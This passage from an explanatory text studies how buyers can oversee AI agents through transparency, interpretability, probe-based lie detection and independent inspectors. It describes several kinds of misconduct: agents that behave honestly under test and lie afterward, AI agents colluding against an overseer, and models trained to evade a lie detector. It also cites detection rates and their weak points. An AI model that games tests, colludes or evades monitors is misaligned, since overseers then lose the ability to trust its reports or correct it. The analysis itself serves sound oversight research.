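Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a partial signal about which of eight programs it faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

When programs required 80 percent confidence and the signals reflected behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough for programs that required 50 percent confidence, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still sustained full cooperation,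 but there was no single threshold.

A more general theorem shows that partial transparency achieves nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses. The pure equilibria then lead to exactly the same outcomes as if the programs couldn't see each other. For example, a buyer might test a supplier's agent on sample cases before trusting it. If the agent can distinguish the tests from real orders, it can be honest in the tests and lie afterward. More testing helps only if the tests could reveal this change in behavior.

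Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on the harm transparency can do. In their application, the cooperating programs are AI agents that collude against an overseer. A marketplace may therefore want to let the buyer see the supplier's program but keep two inspectors from seeing each other's.

#### Why neural networks are harder to read

A buyer can't read a language model's reporting rule from its weights as it could from a short script. Lin and colleagues add that many sets of weights can produce the same behavior. For instance, reordering the units in a layer along with their connections changes the file but not the model's answers, so a buyer that demands an exact match would reject the reordered model.

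Proofs don't easily solve this either. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can determine how every program will behave. Researchers can still prove how particular programs behave, as with DupocBot, but a useful proof about a language model would have to cover the prompts and messages it might receive. Duclaux and colleagues list extending their work from small programs to neural networks as a future step, and they expect tools that interpret a model's internal computation to help.

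### Reading the agent's internals

Bergemann and colleagues model interpretability as a narrower belief about the agent's bias. In the stock example, the buyer lets the supplier's agent set the order but caps it at C. The agent knows the stock θ and orders θ + b or C, whichever is lower. The buyer doesn't know the bias b, but believes it is never negative and has mean μ and variance σ².

When the stock is below C − b, the agent gets its ideal order and the buyer loses b². When the stock is higher, the order is C and the buyer loses (C − θ)². If every stock level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the buyer's expected loss for a given b is

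Cb² − ⅔b³ + (1 − C)³/3.

The average of b² is μ² + σ². Averaging the loss over b and setting its derivative with respect to C to zero gives μ² + σ² = (1 − C)², so the best cap is

C = 1 − √(μ² + σ²).

The formula holds as long as the cap is at least the largest possible bias. If the buyer knows the bias is 0.12, the cap is 0.88, the same as in the binding rule for a known bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.24, its mean is still 0.12, but the cap drops to 0.83 and the buyer's loss rises from 0.0121 to 0.0209.

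Asking the agent about its bias wouldn't help, because an agent with any bias would give whatever answer led to the loosest cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions from which the agents would choose truthfully, so the buyer has to learn about the bias in some other way.

#### Alignment and interpretability

A lower mean bias and a lower variance each let the buyer loosen the cap, and each makes the other more valuable. When the possible biases are symmetric around the mean, a small reduction in variance lowers the loss by C − 2μ per unit of variance. With a standard deviation of 0.06, that rate is 0.63 when the mean bias is 0.12 and 0.80 when it is 0.06. The buyer gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, so knowing its bias affects more orders. A better-understood agent also gets more freedom, which makes further improvements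 in its alignment more useful.

When C is less than 2μ, a narrower belief instead raises the loss. The buyer loses 0.0726 if the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, but 0.0747 if it is certainly 0.4. The cap limits the harm from a bias of 0.5, so the buyer gains more from the chance of a 0.3 bias than it loses from the chance of a 0.5 bias.

Inspection can still help the buyer, because it reveals something about a particular agent, whereas the comparison is between two beliefs with the same mean. If an inspection shows whether the bias is 0.3 or 0.5, the buyer can set a different cap for each, and its average loss falls to 0.0687. Apart from the cost of the inspection, inspecting can't raise the average loss of a buyer that can ignore the result.

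#### Detecting lies from internal activity

Researchers can often detect when an agent states something it believes to be false, although they cannot yet read its bias directly. To detect these lies, they train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activity while the model processes text. A common measure of a probe's accuracy is *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest statement. AUROC is 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for a perfect detector.

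Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probes reached 98.7 and 98.0 percent on two sets of tasks, while the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 97.7 and 97.6 percent.

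Probes can also catch lies that the text doesn't reveal. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, their transcripts looked alike, yet the probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones. Probes could therefore help detect lies that would otherwise never be discovered.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 97.9 percent caught 56.8 percent of falsifications at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. The probe read the activity of one model as it replayed another model's transcripts, which may have made the task harder. If one message in a hundred is a lie and the rates at the 2 percent setting hold, 10,000 messages would produce about 57 correct alarms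 and 198 false ones.

Such a detector may still be enough to support a penalty. By the deterrence formula, a detection rate of 56.8 percent deters lies if the penalty L is at least 0.76 times the gain V. At a rate of 18.9 percent, L must be at least 4.3 times V.

These probes target knowing falsehoods, so they are not designed to catch an agent that has 500 units and reports "at least five", or one that passes on a false figure it believes. They may also miss unfamiliar kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the detectors in an earlier benchmark often failed when moved from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. Probes also need access to the model's internals, and in the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each probe works for only one model.

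#### Training against a detector

Training with a lie detector may make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a probe sends suspicious answers to a careful reviewer and the rest to a less careful one that lies can fool. An undetected lie is given a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average value of a lie is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, so the truth has the higher value whenever p is above 1/3.

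That calculation treats p as fixed. Training can push a model toward the kinds of lies that the detector tends to miss, where p is much lower. With a threshold set to catch 99 percent of lies, undetected deception after training was 34 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 percent for one with 405 billion. The improvement with size is encouraging, but 14 percent is still far above the 1 percent that the threshold might suggest. False alarms could also rise to impractical levels when the detector was trained on a different kind of data than the answers it was judging.

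A model is most likely to learn to evade a detector when training directly rewards a low detector score and also rewards whatever the lie achieves. The study describes earlier work in which models learned to hide unwanted behavior under similar training. In one case, keeping the model close to its original version, or giving the detector's penalty enough weight, prevented this. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used the detector only to help label the training examples, so the model never received the detector's score as a reward.

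### Who checks the inspector

A buyer seldom has access to the supplier's model, so it may have to rely on an inspector's report. The inspector then has private information and perhaps an interest in the decision, so the buyer seems to face the same problem with the inspector as it did with the supplier.

Some checks don't require an inspector. A buyer can run a proof checker itself, and the protocol with snapshots lets a weak verifier check a single untrusted agent without help from a truthful agent.

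When an inspector is necessary, its claim may be easier to verify than the supplier's. Nobody can recount last month's warehouse stock, but a second inspector can run the same probe on the same weights and transcripts and compare the scores. This can expose a false inspection report, which makes penalties effective again. A single inspection can also inform the buyer's trust in thousands of later messages, provided the supplier keeps using the inspected model. Attestation can help confirm that it does.

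The monitor can be biased too. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor with its own bias, which the designer doesn't know. The monitor observes a stronger agent's bias and chooses that agent's reward rule from a set the designer has fixed. They construct a set for which the monitor's best choice always leads the stronger agent to take the action the human wants. But this requires the monitor to see the stronger agent's bias correctly, and both agents to respond to rewards.

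The objection is strongest when only the company that sells the agent can inspect it. The company profits from the buyer's trust, so its claim that the agent is honest is cheap talk unless the company provides evidence or has something to lose. Letting several inspectors with no stake in the sale examine the agent would help, but if the inspectors are themselves AI agents, they may collude with each other or with the agent they inspect.
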